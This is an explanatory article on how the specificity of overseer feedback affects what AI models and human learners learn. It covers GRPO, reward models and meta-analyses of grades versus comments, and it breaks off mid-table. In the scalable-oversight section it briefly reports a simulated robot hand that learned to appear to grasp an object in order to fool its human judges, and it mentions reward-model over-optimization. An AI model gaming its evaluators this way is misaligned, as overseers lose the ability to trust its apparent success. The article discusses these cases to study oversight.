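# How the specificity of overseer feedback shapes what a model learns

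## What feedback is and how it enters a model's training

Feedback is information that a learner receives about its own work and can use to do the work differently. When developers train an AI model, the feedback comes from an overseer, which is a person, another model or a program whose judgments the developers use to train or correct the model. Overseers differ in how much detail they give. A teacher can just grade an essay, or can also mark the weak paragraph and explain what is wrong with it. Educational psychologists call this property feedback specificity. *Focus on Formative Feedback* (Shute, 2008), a review of more than 100 publications, defines it as "the level of information presented in feedback messages". More specific feedback conveys more about what was wrong or right, where, why, and what to do instead.

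### Six kinds of feedback on one program

Suppose an overseer asks a model for a program that returns the largest number in a list, and the model writes this:

```
1  def largest(numbers):
2      best = 0
3      for n in numbers:
4          if n > best:
5              best = n
6      return best
```

The program correctly returns 8 for the list 3, 8, 5. For the list −4, −2, −9, it returns 0, which is not in the list, because line 2 starts the search at 0 and no negative number is greater than 0. An overseer who has noticed the failure can respond in at least six ways.

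| Kind of feedback | What the overseer gives | What the learner still has to work out |
|---|---|---|
| Bare verdict | "Wrong." | Where the fault is, what it is and how to repair it |
| Score | "6 out of 10." | The same, with a hint that much of the program is sound |
| Comparison | "This other program is better." | Which difference between the two programs matters |
| Location | "The fault is in line 2." | What is wrong with line 2 |
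| Explanation | "Line 2 starts at 0, so a list of negative numbers gives 0." | What to write instead |
| Full correction | `best = numbers[0]` | Why the old line failed |

This ordering of feedback by specificity is approximate in places. A full correction contains the right line but not the reason for it, which an explanation can give. Shute's ranking of feedback types runs from simple verification up through error flagging to several kinds of explanation, and it puts the correct answer near the bottom. That makes sense for a quiz, where the correct answer may be a single letter, but a corrected program contains much more information.

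The order of score and comparison in the table is also debatable. A comparison alone leaves out how much better the preferred answer is. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the problem with an evaluator who always values actions of type A at 1. Actions of type B are worth 10, but the evaluator recognizes this only 40% of the time and otherwise values them at 0. Type A then wins 60% of the comparisons, although type B has the higher average value, at 4. Comparison ranks above score in the table only because it comes with a second answer that a learner can study.

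More specific feedback usually takes the overseer more effort. Casper and colleagues describe a tradeoff between richness and efficiency. They note that people find it easier to compare two answers than to score one, and their scores are often inconsistent. Corrections take still more effort and depend on the evaluator's skill. Language can convey a lot of information per judgment, but people word things imprecisely, which makes their comments hard to convert into a reward.

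### From feedback to weights

A language model's weights are a very large set of adjustable numbers that determine how it turns a text into a probability for each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Training changes the weights so that some tokens become more probable in a given context and others less. Feedback of any kind has a lasting effect on the model only if some procedure converts it into changes to the weights.

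Imitation, which developers call supervised fine-tuning, is the most direct procedure. Someone supplies a good answer, and training raises the probability of each of its tokens, given the request and the preceding tokens. Lambert (2025) calls this a per-token update in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. The penalty for a token to which the model gave probability p is −log p, so a token with p = 0.99 contributes about 0.01 and one with p = 0.05 contributes about 3. If the overseer supplies the corrected program, most of the penalty therefore comes from the new text in line 2, even though nobody has marked line 2 as the fault. The drawback is that someone has to be able to write the right answer.

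Reinforcement learning does without one. The model writes its own answers, an overseer gives each a number called the reward, and the procedure makes the tokens of well-rewarded answers more probable and those of badly rewarded answers less so. The reward can be a bare verdict (1 if the program passes every test, 0 if it does not) or a score. One widely used algorithm is GRPO, short for group relative policy optimization, which comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The model writes a group of answers to the same question, and the algorithm compares each answer's reward with the average of the group. The difference is the answer's advantage. In its simplest form,

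Aᵢ = Rᵢ − μ

where Rᵢ is the reward of answer i and μ is the group's average reward. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives an example with five answers, three of them correct. The average is 0.6, so each correct answer gets an advantage of +0.4 and each wrong one −0.6. The original version of GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards (0.49 in this case), which turns the two values into about +0.82 and −1.22. On very easy or very hard questions that standard deviation can be tiny, and dividing by it can make training unstable. For that reason, as the overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains, a later variant called Dr. GRPO drops the division.

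Every token of an answer gets the same advantage. If the faulty program above is one of the two wrong answers, the 0 in line 2 gets −0.6, and so do the loop and the return statement, which are correct. The model can still learn from this because the advantages in a group add up to zero. Where all five programs open with the same line, the upward and downward pushes on that line cancel, leaving a net push only where right and wrong programs differ. Training can therefore locate the fault, but only statistically, over many attempts and with a lot of noise. If all five programs fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. When each attempt has a 10% chance of success, this happens in 59% of groups of five.

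A team at Alibaba argues in *FIPO* (2026) that this uniform credit limits models' performance, because the algorithm gives decisive steps and trivial tokens equal weight. Their method reweights each token by how much the probabilities of the text after it have shifted during training. With it, a 32-billion-parameter model reached a peak of 58.0% on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, against 50.0% for the baseline. Both runs used bare verdicts from the overseer and differed only in how the algorithm distributed credit among the tokens.

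An overseer who can locate a mistake can also include that information in the reward. *DeepSeekMath* includes a variant called process supervision, in which a reward model scores each step of an answer. After rescaling the scores, the algorithm gives each token the sum of the scores for its own step and all later ones. A low score for a mistake therefore lowers the totals for that step and the steps before it, but not for the steps after it. For example, if three steps have rescaled scores of +0.5, −1.5 and +0.5, with the mistake in the second, tokens in the first step get −0.5, those in the second get −1.0, and those in the third get +0.5.

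Comparisons take a detour through a reward model, which is a model trained to imitate an overseer's judgments. People look at two answers to the same request and choose one. The reward model gives each answer a number r, and the standard assumption, named after the statisticians Bradley and Terry, is that the probability of people preferring answer 1 to answer 2 is

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

If the reward model scores one response 1 point above another, it gives that response a probability of about 73% of being preferred. A 2-point lead gives about 88%. Training adjusts the reward model until it gives high probability to the choices people actually made. Developers then run reinforcement learning on the main model, using the reward model's scores as the reward. In Lambert's account of InstructGPT, the 2022 model that set this pattern, OpenAI first trained the model to imitate about 10,000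 examples, then built a reward model using 33,000 prompts, and finally ran reinforcement learning on 31,000 prompts.

The reward model learns which answer people chose in each pair, but not why they chose it. It has to infer what made the chosen answers better, and it can infer wrongly. Training the main model hard enough against the reward model leads to over-optimization, in which the reward model's score keeps rising while the overseer's own judgment of the work falls. Developers usually limit this by penalizing the main model for drifting too far from its starting point.

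Explanatory feedback, given in words, needs another route into training. A model can read a comment and revise its answer, but this doesn't change its weights, so it may repeat the mistake for the next user who asks for the same program. In *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, Song, Chen and colleagues (2026) have the model write a program, receive a judge's comment, and revise the program in response. They then train the model to produce the revised program from the original request alone. Each revision is weighted by its advantage, which is its reward minus the average reward of the first attempts, so a good revision counts most when first attempts usually fail. In a second method, they train the model to predict the judge's comments. They describe an ordinary reward as a single bit of information per answer and a full demonstration as the opposite extreme,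 with comments in between.

Developers combine these procedures. Lambert divides current practice into imitation, training on preferences and reinforcement learning with checkable rewards. Several recent recipes end with multi-teacher on-policy distillation, in which specialized teacher models pass their skills to a single student model, which learns from its own attempts. Kimi K3 had nine such teachers, and DeepSeek V4 and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra each had more than ten. Because bare verdicts are only one part of a modern model's training, it is hard to trace any one habit of the finished model to one kind of feedback.

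### Effect size

Researchers who study human learners report the benefit of one kind of feedback over another as an effect size, written d. It is the difference between two groups' averages, measured in standard deviations. For example, if pupils who received comments average 75 points on a test, pupils who received only grades average 70, and scores in both groups have a standard deviation of 10, then d = (75 − 70) / 10 = 0.5. The average pupil in the comments group then scores higher than about 69% of the grades group, if the scores follow a bell curve.

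Actual effect sizes depend heavily on what the researchers compared and when they tested. Shute cites an analysis of computer-based teaching in which feedback, compared with no feedback, had an effect size of 0.80 on immediate tests and 0.35 on delayed ones. On the test above, those would be gains of 8 and 3.5 points. Papers on AI training mostly report accuracy in percent, and a gain of ten percentage points has no fixed equivalent in d. We can therefore compare the direction of effects across the two literatures, but not directly their sizes.

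### Scalable oversight

All six kinds of feedback on the faulty program assume that the overseer understands the program. For much of what developers now want from models, that assumption may often not hold. Casper and colleagues define scalable oversight as the ability to supervise models effectively with limited resources and bandwidth. BlueDot, which runs a course on AI alignment, applies the term to techniques that help people give accurate feedback on complex tasks, and notes that the field has no clear consensus on which techniques count. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) uses the term more narrowly, for weaker AI systems supervising stronger ones. Proposed methods include breaking a task into parts that people can check, having an AI assistant point out flaws, and letting two models argue opposite sides before a human judge.

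Specificity matters here because overseers can often tell that an output is wrong without being able to say what is wrong with it. Someone who sees a 50,000-line program crash can correctly report that it is wrong without knowing which line is to blame. In other cases, overseers misjudge the output itself. Casper and colleagues cite an experiment in which human evaluators missed over half of the critical errors in a model's summaries, even with unlimited time. They also describe a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object. The people judging it saw only flat images, and the hand learned to move in front of the object instead of toward it. Longer comments from those judges would not have helped, because they could not see the error.

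### Speed of learning and content of learning

The claim that more specific feedback is better raises two separate questions. The first is whether such feedback helps the learner reach a given standard in fewer attempts, and the second is whether it changes the rule or aim the learner ends up with.

The faulty program illustrates both cases. Suppose the overseer's tests include lists that contain only negative numbers. A model that receives only verdicts may write dozens of variants before one passes, while a model that also receives the explanation may need one revision. Both end up with a working program, but the explanation gets the model there faster. Now suppose that every list in the tests contains at least one positive number. The faulty program is judged "right" every time, because the rules "return the largest number" and "return the largest number, or 0 if that is larger" give the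 same answers on these lists. Even a million more such tests would not distinguish the two rules. This feedback is underspecified, and a single sentence from the overseer about negative numbers could change what the model learns.

Casper and colleagues point out that many different reward models can fit the same human feedback, even with unlimited data. They also note that if confident-sounding answers in the original model's output tend to be correct, a reward model can learn to favor confidence and then reinforce it, even though every judgment it learned from was accurate. BlueDot warns that perfectly accurate feedback may not teach a model what its developers wanted in every situation.

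Specific feedback can also leave it unclear which rule the model should learn. A model that receives `best = numbers[0]` might learn to start a search from the first item of the list, or might learn only what line 2 of this one exercise should contain. In an experiment that Shute reports, students given the correct answer did better than students given general advice on tests of retention, but not on tests of transfer to new tasks. An experiment that measures accuracy only on problems like those in training can therefore show how quickly a model learns, but finding out which rule it learned requires test cases where the candidate rules give different answers, such as a list of negative numbers.

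## What studies of human learners found about grades, comments and detailed feedback

Educational researchers have compared kinds of feedback in hundreds of studies of schoolchildren, students and trainees. They combine the results using meta-analysis, which averages many studies and gives more weight to the more precise ones. *The Power of Feedback Revisited* (Wisniewski, Zierer and Hattie, 2020) pooled 435 of the original studies behind 32 earlier meta-analyses. These studies included 994 effects and about 61,000 participants.

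Wisniewski and colleagues found an average feedback effect of d = 0.55, which fell to 0.48 after they removed 35 extreme values. The most extreme came from research on music as a reward for learning, where an earlier analyst had reported five effects above 5 and two above 10. No known teaching method raises pupils' scores by ten standard deviations, and Wisniewski and colleagues could not work out how the analyst had derived these numbers from the original papers. At d = 0.48, the average learner with feedback does better than about 68% of learners without it, if scores follow a bell curve. Feedback can also do harm, since 17% of the effects in the full set were negative.

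### Three types of feedback

Wisniewski and colleagues then sorted the effects by how much information the feedback contained. Reinforcement or punishment uses pleasant or unpleasant consequences to make a behavior more or less frequent, and it gives the learner very little information about the task. Corrective feedback typically includes whether an answer is right and what the right answer is. For physical and practical skills, it may also cover how the learner performed. High-information feedback contains all of this and also helps learners with self-regulation, which means monitoring their own attention, emotions or motivation as they work.

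| Type of feedback | Number of effects | d | Confidence interval | Share of the comparison group that the average learner outscores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement or punishment | 39 | 0.24 | 0.06 to 0.43 | 59% |
| Corrective | 238 | 0.46 | 0.39 to 0.55 | 68% |
| High-information | 42 | 0.99 | 0.82 to 1.15 | 84% |

They concluded that feedback is more effective the more information it contains. The gaps in the table are too large to be sampling noise, but there are several other reasons to doubt that information alone produced them.

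The comparison of these three types of feedback is between studies, not between learners randomly assigned to each type. A study of rewards in a kindergarten differs from a study of detailed coaching at a university in much more than the feedback. The average effect also depended on study design. It was 0.42 in studies with a control group and 0.63 in studies that only tested the same learners before and after, partly because learners may improve over time for other reasons. If the high-information studies more often lacked a control group, some of their advantage would come from that. Wisniewski and colleagues looked at each study characteristic separately, so their results don't settle whether it did.

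The categories are also broad. Corrective feedback includes both bare verdicts and correct answers, which differ a lot in specificity. Mead (2023), a science education researcher, notes that the definition leaves it unclear how much of this feedback, if any, dealt with the learner's way of working. High-information feedback combines detailed information about the task with help in self-regulation, so we can't tell from its average effect of 0.99 which part was responsible. Wisniewski and colleagues credit feedback that explains why learners made their mistakes. In that passage they say the category "sometimes" includes self-regulation help, although their definition requires it.

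Coders assigned the types of feedback by reading the studies' abstracts. Two coders who read the same abstracts usually agreed, but an abstract may not describe the feedback well enough to classify it correctly. Only 319 of the 959 effects left after outliers were removed have a type.

Results also vary widely within each type. A statistic called I² estimates the share of variation between results beyond what chance would produce in samples of that size. It was 83% for all the studies together and fell only to 81% when they were sorted by type of feedback. Most of the reasons feedback works in one study and fails in another therefore lie outside the three categories, and a particular teacher's detailed comments may have a larger or smaller effect than the average of 0.99.

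Publication bias probably inflates the numbers too. Small studies have noisy results, so if journals prefer large positive effects, the small studies they publish will show larger effects than the big ones. Wisniewski and colleagues found this pattern in journal articles but not in dissertations, which students complete whatever the result. The average effect was 0.49 in the articles and 0.36 in the dissertations. This bias would exaggerate the advantage of high-information feedback only if it affected studies of that feedback more than other studies, which nobody has shown.

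Finally, the evidence is old. The median study dates from 1985, and only 15% of the effects come from the 15 years before the analysis. Estimates in this field have tended to shrink as methods improved. Hattie, a co-author of the 2020 analysis, had earlier put the average effect of feedback at 0.79, in a synthesis that counted some studies more than once. Estimates also fell for formative assessment, which means testing pupils during a course to guide their learning. In a 2019 article for *Kappan*, the education researcher Thomas Guskey contrasts early estimates of 0.70 to 0.90 with a later average of 0.25 from a review of more than 300 studies.

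### Verdicts, correct answers and explanations

Research on computer-based teaching tests specificity more cleanly, because a program can give every learner the same kind of message after every question. *Effects of feedback in a computer-based learning environment on students' learning outcomes* (Van der Kleij, Feskens and Eggen, 2015) combined 70 effects from 40 such studies and compared three kinds of feedback. Telling learners only whether they were right had an average effect of 0.05 standard deviations, giving them the correct answer 0.32, and giving elaborated feedback, such as an explanation, 0.49. On a test with a standard deviation of 10 points, those effects would be worth about half a point, 3 points and 5 points.

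Explanations had the clearest advantage on higher-order outcomes, which require learners to apply what they know rather than just recall it. This suggests that explanations affect which rule learners learn, as well as how quickly they learn.

A newer meta-analysis, by Cai and colleagues in 2023, also separates the types of feedback whose combination made the high-information category hard to interpret. It covers 182 effects from 61 studies of learning with technology, including tutoring programs and educational games. The average effect compared with no feedback was 0.44, according to EdCentral, an education research site. Clearing House Unterricht, a research service at the Technical University of Munich, reports the results by type of feedback in a short review, *Lernen in technologiegestützten Lernumgebungen* (2026).

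| Kind of feedback | Van der Kleij and colleagues | Cai and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Bare verdict | 0.05 | 0.23 |
| Correct answer | 0.32 | 0.36 |
| Explanation | 0.49 | 0.69 |
| Help with monitoring one's own learning | – | 0.52 |

Explanations alone did at least as well as help with self-monitoring, so self-regulation is unlikely to explain the whole advantage of high-information feedback in Wisniewski and colleagues' analysis. The estimates are rough, though, since each one in the right-hand column comes from 7 to 14 studies, and these are again comparisons between studies.

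Mertens, Finn and Lindner (2022), in *Effects of computer-based feedback on lower- and higher-order learning outcomes*, addressed part of that problem with a network meta-analysis, which combines direct and indirect comparisons. If some experiments compare explanations with no feedback and others compare bare verdicts with no feedback, researchers can use that shared baseline to estimate how explanations compare with verdicts. From 77 experiments and 163 effects, they concluded that elaborated feedback is probably the most effective kind for both recall and transfer to new problems. Bare verdicts did worse than every other kind of feedback, including a format where learners keep answering until they get the question right.

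These analyses agree on the order but not on whether a bare verdict helps. An effect of 0.05 is close to zero, while 0.23 is modest but useful. *A meta-analysis of the effects of context, content, and task factors* (2024) supports the more favorable view. It covers 116 interventions with digital feedback, which had an average effect of 0.41, and found that even simple verification was more effective than no feedback.

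Töllner, Kuhl and Besser (2026), in *Feedback complexities interact with prior knowledge*, compared kinds of feedback directly. They randomly assigned 190 seventh-graders in Lower Saxony, Germany, to four groups, which all worked through 26 exercises on adding fractions, a topic from the year before. One group received no feedback, and another learned only whether each answer was right. The other two groups also received an explanation after a wrong answer. One group's explanations covered the underlying concept, and the other's covered the procedure.

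After adjustment for pupils' prior knowledge, only the groups that received explanations did significantly better than the group without feedback, but they didn't do significantly better than the pupils who received bare verdicts. This doesn't show that explanations add nothing, because the trial was small. Each group had about 48 pupils, and a simple comparison of two groups that size would miss a true difference of 0.44, the gap between verdicts and explanations in Van der Kleij and colleagues' averages, about four times in ten. Adjusting for the pretest makes a miss less likely, but not enough for the trial to settle the question by itself.

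Töllner and colleagues also found that explaining the concept weakened the link between what pupils knew at the start and how well they did at the end. Pupils with little prior knowledge benefited most. The paper cites earlier research in which learners who already knew a lot gained more from a correct answer with a basic procedure than from elaborated feedback. An explanation therefore seems to help less when learners could have worked out more of it alone.

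### Grades against comments

*A meta-analysis on the impact of grades and comments on academic motivation* (Koenka, Linnenbrink-Garcia and colleagues, 2021) reports four meta-analyses of studies in elementary and secondary schools. Pupils who received grades achieved more than pupils who received no feedback, but their motivation was worse. Pupils who received written comments had higher achievement and better motivation than pupils who received grades. Some of the differences in motivation were small, and the results varied with the subject, the type of comment and the pupils' level of achievement.

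Grades can improve achievement while lowering motivation, which suggests that a grade has two effects. Pupils benefit from the information it gives about the quality of their work, but it also changes how they feel about the work, and that change often does not help. The best-known experiment on grades and comments shows how strong this second effect can be.

Butler (1988), in *Enhancing and Undermining Intrinsic Motivation*, randomly assigned 12 classes of Israeli fifth- and sixth-graders to three conditions, four classes to each. All the pupils took part, but in each condition she analyzed only 22 from the top quarter of their classes and 22 from the bottom quarter, 132 in total.

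In the first of three sessions, the pupils spent ten minutes building words from a set of letters and ten minutes thinking of unusual uses for objects, expecting no evaluation. Two days later, they got their work back with feedback, then did new tasks expecting the same kind of feedback. Three hours after that, they received feedback on the second session and did a final set of tasks that they knew nobody would evaluate.

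The feedback was as follows:

- **Comments:** one sentence that praised something the pupil had done and suggested one improvement. For example, a pupil might read that they had thought of quite a few correct words and could perhaps think of more long ones.
- **Grades:** a number from 40 to 99, which Butler fitted to a bell curve. Pupils were aware that it showed how they had done relative to their classmates.
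- **Grades and comments:** both of these together.

Butler had pupils rate their interest in the tasks from 1 to 7. The table shows those ratings and the scores on the word task, which was equally difficult in the first and third sessions.

| Feedback and prior achievement | Word score, session 1 | Word score, session 3 | Interest, session 1 | Interest, session 2 | Interest, session 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
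| Comments, high achievers | 18.8 | 24.3 | 6.0 | 6.3 | 6.6 |
| Comments, low achievers | 10.1 | 13.5 | 6.1 | 6.2 | 6.5 |
| Grades, high achievers | 19.6 | 16.5 | 6.4 | 5.6 | 4.5 |
| Grades, low achievers | 9.9 | 8.6 | 6.3 | 3.5 | 4.4 |
| Both, high achievers | 19.6 | 11.8 | 6.4 | 5.7 | 5.0 |
| Both, low achievers | 9.6 | 5.8 | 6.3 | 4.0 | 4.9 |

Pupils who received comments improved, while those who received grades got worse. By the third session, the gap between the two groups on the word task was about 1.0 standard deviations for high achievers and 0.7 for low achievers. Scores on the unusual uses task followed a similar pattern. Adding a comment to a grade did not help, and pupils who received both did worst on the word task.

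This last result is hard to explain by the information pupils received. Pupils who received a grade and a comment had everything the comments group had, plus a number, so they should have done at least as well if only the information mattered. Butler's comments also contained only criteria for success that every pupil had already heard at the start of the session, so a comment just directed the pupil's attention to one of them.

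In the comments group, pupils followed the suggestion in their comment closely. Of those told they could write more short words, 87% wrote more short words in the final session than in the first, while 27% wrote more long ones. Of those told they could write more long words, over 90% did. The suggestion made little difference when a grade accompanied the comment. Only 35% of the pupils told they could write more long words wrote more of them, but so did 25% of those told they could write more short words. When Butler later asked pupils to recall their feedback, 95% of the comments group remembered at least part of the comment. Only 45% of the group given both did, although nearly all of them remembered the grade.

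Butler considered whether the first pattern arose simply because her suggestions usually concerned whatever a pupil had done least well, where the pupil had the most room to improve. But the pupils who also received grades had just as much room, and they didn't improve in the same way.

### What Butler's experiment supports

Many writers cite this study as proof that teachers should give comments and no grades, though Guskey (2019), in *Grades Versus Comments*, says few of them seem to have read it. He points out that Butler's grades ranked pupils against each other and did not show what they had learned. Grades that measure progress toward a clear standard might have had different effects, and so might comments such as "You need to work harder". He also notes that the study leaves out the middle half of each class. These objections are sound, and they limit what schools can conclude from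 the study.

Guskey's further claim, that grades harmed only low achievers, fits the second session but not the third. High achievers kept most of their interest while they expected another grade. Once they knew no more grades were coming, their interest dropped to 4.5, about the same as for low achievers, and their word scores fell below their starting level.

The experiment also has a statistical weakness. Butler assigned whole classes to the conditions but analyzed the pupils as if they were independent. With four classes per condition, one class that had a bad day would count as about 11 separate pieces of evidence. Her significance tests therefore overstate how certain the results are, although the effects are large and consistent across the tasks.

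Talbert's *Words, numbers, or nothing?* describes an earlier study by Butler and Nisan that, unlike the 1988 experiment, included a group without feedback. In it, 261 sixth-graders did similar tasks. On the word task, grades worked as well as comments, and both worked better than no feedback. On the task that called for original ideas, comments worked better than grades, and grades were no better than no feedback. Grades may be enough to get pupils to produce more of what they already know how to produce, but may give them little help with work that has no obvious next step.

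Evidence on combining grades with comments is mixed, but comments can still help when they accompany a grade. Guskey describes a 1958 experiment by the psychologist Ellis Page in which 74 teachers marked a test and randomly divided their pupils into three groups. All pupils received a score and a letter grade. One group also received a stock phrase that matched the grade, such as "Let's raise this grade!" for an F, and another received individual comments. On the next test, the pupils given stock phrases did better than those given only grades, and those given individual comments did better still. The stock phrases added no information about the work beyond the grade, so their benefit presumably came from encouragement. Koenka ran a more recent experiment in math and science courses, and according to Ohio State University, students who received grades with written comments showed higher intrinsic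 motivation afterward.

### When more detail leads to less learning

Most of these studies test learners on material close to what they practiced, often soon afterward. Goodman, Wood and Hendrickx (2004), in *Feedback specificity, exploration, and learning*, varied the specificity of feedback during practice and later tested people without feedback, including on a modified version of the task. More specific feedback improved performance during practice, but the benefit did not last or carry over to the modified task. People who received more specific feedback also explored less while they practiced.

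Kluger and DeNisi had already observed that some of the data conflict with the idea that more specific feedback is always better, and two follow-up experiments suggest why. Goodman and Wood (2004), in *Feedback specificity, learning opportunities, and learning*, found that specific feedback helped people learn how to respond when things were going well, but made it harder for them to learn how to respond when things were going badly. Part of the reason is that a trainee who receives precise guidance at every step may seldom get into serious trouble, and so gets little practice in getting out of it.

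In *Feedback specificity, information processing, and transfer of training* (Goodman, Wood and Chen, 2011), 48 trainees thought aloud while working on a computer simulation called Furniture Factory. Those given less specific feedback did more deliberate reasoning and ran into more of the difficult parts of the task. As a result, they learned different things than trainees given more specific feedback.

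These results do not show that vague feedback is better. Goodman, Wood and Hendrickx suggest that people who received more specific feedback and those who received less may have learned in different but equally beneficial ways. The results also do not flatly contradict the advantage of explanations on transfer tests, because a message can be very specific about what to do next without explaining why, and a learner who follows it may succeed without finding out. The tasks in the two sets of studies also differ. A pupil adding fractions answers separate questions, while each decision in a simulation can affect which situations the learner faces next.

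### Information and motivation

The differences between pupils and AI models matter for only some of these findings. Butler's results depend heavily on what pupils paid attention to and whether they still wanted to do the task. A pupil who sees a disappointing grade may stop before reading the comment. Reinforcement learning changes a model's weights in response to the reward whether or not the model has anything like interest in the task. So there is no good reason to expect that adding a score to a comment would spoil a model's training as it spoiled the pupils' work, or that a stock phrase of encouragement would improve it.

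The finding that explanations help more than correct answers, and correct answers more than bare verdicts, is more likely to generalize beyond human learners. In the faulty program example, an explanation helps by shortening the search for the fault, which doesn't depend on the learner feeling pride or boredom. The best support for this argument comes from the computer-based studies, where the messages are mostly about the task and explanations have the greatest advantage on new kinds of problems. Motivation still plays some part in those studies. Töllner and colleagues cite work showing that many students read feedback and then do nothing with it, and that explanations make bad news less discouraging. Some part of the advantage for humans may therefore come from keeping learners engaged, and that part would not carry over to a model.

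The effect of prior knowledge should also carry over from people to models, because it depends on what the feedback adds to what the learner already knows. If explanations mainly help learners who could not have found the fault themselves, a model that already solves most problems of a given kind should gain less from an explanation than a model that rarely solves them.

The reduced exploration that Goodman and colleagues found may partly reflect people's willingness to rely on the feedback instead of thinking for themselves, and it isn't obvious that a model would react the same way. But what a learner encounters during practice matters for any learner. If an overseer corrects a model's programs so early and so precisely that the model never has to deal with a failed test, its training will contain few examples of recovery from failure. The model may then perform very well with the overseer's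 help but poorly on the first difficult problem it faces alone.

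## Feedback about the task and feedback about the learner

Butler's pupils made little use of a helpful comment when a grade came with it. Feedback can evidently do harm through what it makes people think about. *The effects of feedback interventions on performance* (Kluger and DeNisi, 1996), a meta-analysis, combined 607 effect sizes from 23,663 observations, comparing people who were told how well they were doing a task with people who were not. Feedback improved performance on average (d = 0.41), but more than a third of the interventions lowered it. Sampling error could not explain the negative results. The type of news could not explain them either, because praise for success and reports of failure had similar average effects.

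Most psychologists had expected feedback to help, whether it was positive or negative. Kluger and DeNisi's *Feedback Interventions* (1998) traces this expectation to Edward Thorndike's law of effect, which treated good news as a reward that strengthens correct behavior and bad news as a punishment that weakens errors. On this view, more specific feedback should help more. An influential 1956 review then presented feedback as improving both learning and motivation. It cited a machine that immediately showed students whether their test answers were right, but left out the inventor's report that the machine had reduced learning in some cases, such as Russian vocabulary.

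### How feedback moves attention

In Kluger and DeNisi's feedback intervention theory, people compare feedback with a goal or standard and try to close any gap between the two. Their attention is limited, so they act only on the gaps they attend to. Feedback changes their behavior by changing where their attention goes.

Feedback can direct a learner's attention to the details of the task, to motivation for the task as a whole, or to the self. For the student who wrote the faulty program for finding the largest number in a list, "Line 2 starts at the wrong value" directs attention to a detail. "You have passed 6 tests out of 10" leads the student to compare the result with a target and decide how hard to keep trying. "You're not cut out for programming" makes the student think about what kind of person they are. The theory predicts that feedback helps less as attention moves toward the self.

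Kluger and DeNisi give two reasons for this. Thinking about oneself uses mental resources that the task needs, and it produces emotions that can interfere with the work. The harm should be greatest on difficult tasks, so the people who most need feedback may benefit least from it. On easy tasks, attention to the self may even improve performance, as an audience can.

To test the theory, Kluger and DeNisi compared studies whose feedback had a given feature with studies whose feedback did not. These comparisons used 470 of the effects, which averaged 0.38.

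| Feature of the feedback or task | d with the feature | d without it |
|---|---|---|
| Gives the correct solution | 0.43 | 0.25 |
| Shows change since earlier attempts | 0.55 | 0.28 |
| Comes from a computer | 0.41 | 0.23 |
| Contains praise | 0.09 | 0.34 |
| Is designed to discourage | −0.14 | 0.33 |
| Threatens self-esteem (high or low threat) | 0.08 | 0.47 |
| Task is very complex (or not complex) | 0.03 | 0.55 |

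On a test with a standard deviation of 10 points, feedback with praise would raise scores by about 1 point and feedback without praise by more than 3. Hattie and Timperley (2007), in *The Power of Feedback*, reprint these figures but mislabel the top row as comparing feedback on correct answers with feedback on incorrect ones. This error has led to the claim that people learn more from hearing about their successes, which the row does not support.

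The pattern fits the theory, though a simpler explanation covers part of it. Praise may have a small effect simply because it gives people little information about the task. But a lack of information should leave performance unchanged, so it can't explain why feedback designed to discourage people made them perform worse than people who received no feedback. The figures are again comparisons between studies, and they measure performance, not lasting learning.

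Kluger and DeNisi found that feedback helped more when people also had a difficult goal (0.51, against 0.30 without one). They warn that feedback without clear goals makes recipients more likely to pursue goals the provider did not intend. They offer this as practical advice and did not test which goals people adopted.

### Task, process, self-regulation and self

Hattie and Timperley turned the distinction between task and self into a four-level scheme that many teachers now use. The comments below on the faulty program illustrate each level.

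| Level | What the feedback is about | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Whether the work is right, and what it lacks | "This returns 0 for a list of negative numbers." |
| Process | The method behind the work | "Take the starting value from the data instead of assuming one." |
| Self-regulation | How learners check and direct their own work | "You know which inputs often cause trouble. Try them before you finish." |
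| Self | The learner as a person | "You're a talented programmer." |

Hattie and Timperley argue in "The Power of Feedback" that feedback about process and self-regulation helps deep understanding most, and feedback about the self helps least. Task-level feedback can be powerful, particularly when a learner has misunderstood something, but its benefits often don't carry over to other tasks. In one study they cite, students improved only on the questions they had received feedback on.

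The four levels describe what feedback is about, not how specific it is. "Wrong" is about the task and gives almost no detail, while a page-long character assessment is about the self and may be very detailed. Extra detail can also hinder learning within a level. Hattie and Timperley describe an experiment in which children learned to rotate an on-screen "turtle" by typing commands. When the children received very specific feedback after each attempt, they could not use successive turns to estimate the angle. When they received less of this feedback, they used strategies that covered more of the problem.

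Praise for the self may be harmful as well as ineffective. Hattie and Timperley cite six studies by Mueller and Dweck of elementary school pupils. Pupils who received feedback about their ability cared more about performing well than about learning, and after a failure they did worse and enjoyed the tasks less. A possible reason is that children who learn to credit success to being clever can just as easily blame failure on not being clever. Brummelman and colleagues (2014) similarly argue in *On feeding those hungry for praise* that children praised as persons when they succeed may conclude that they are unworthy when they fail.

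Learners can also take feedback about the task as a message about themselves. In experiments by Meyer and colleagues that Hattie and Timperley describe, older students who saw a teacher praise someone for a success, or respond neutrally to a failure, inferred that the teacher thought the person had little ability. They inferred the opposite from criticism after a failure, since a teacher who criticizes presumably expected better. Younger children took praise and criticism at face value.

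Vague feedback leaves more room for such inferences. According to Hattie and Timperley, evaluations whose grounds are unclear tend to produce uncertain self-images and poor performance. They also quote Berglas and Jones, who studied people who put obstacles in their own way to have an excuse for failing. Berglas and Jones thought many of these people had received plenty of rewards, but in ways that left them "deeply uncertain about what the reward was for".

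### Criticism with instructions

If criticism does harm by turning attention to the self, instructions for improving should limit the harm by turning attention back to the work. *A Meta-Analysis of Negative Feedback on Intrinsic Motivation* (Fong, Patall and colleagues, 2018) examined this in 78 studies. Intrinsic motivation is the wish to do something because it is interesting or enjoyable. Researchers measured it by asking people how much they liked the task, or by timing how long they continued when they were free to stop.

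Overall, people who received negative feedback were about as motivated as people who received neutral feedback or none. Compared with people who received positive feedback, they were less motivated, by 0.37 standard deviations, and thought themselves much less competent, by 0.90.

Fong and colleagues calculated each average with both a fixed-effect model, which assumes that all the studies estimate one true effect, and a random-effects model, which allows the true effect to differ between studies.

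| Negative feedback | Compared with neutral or no feedback: fixed | Random | Compared with positive feedback: fixed | Random |
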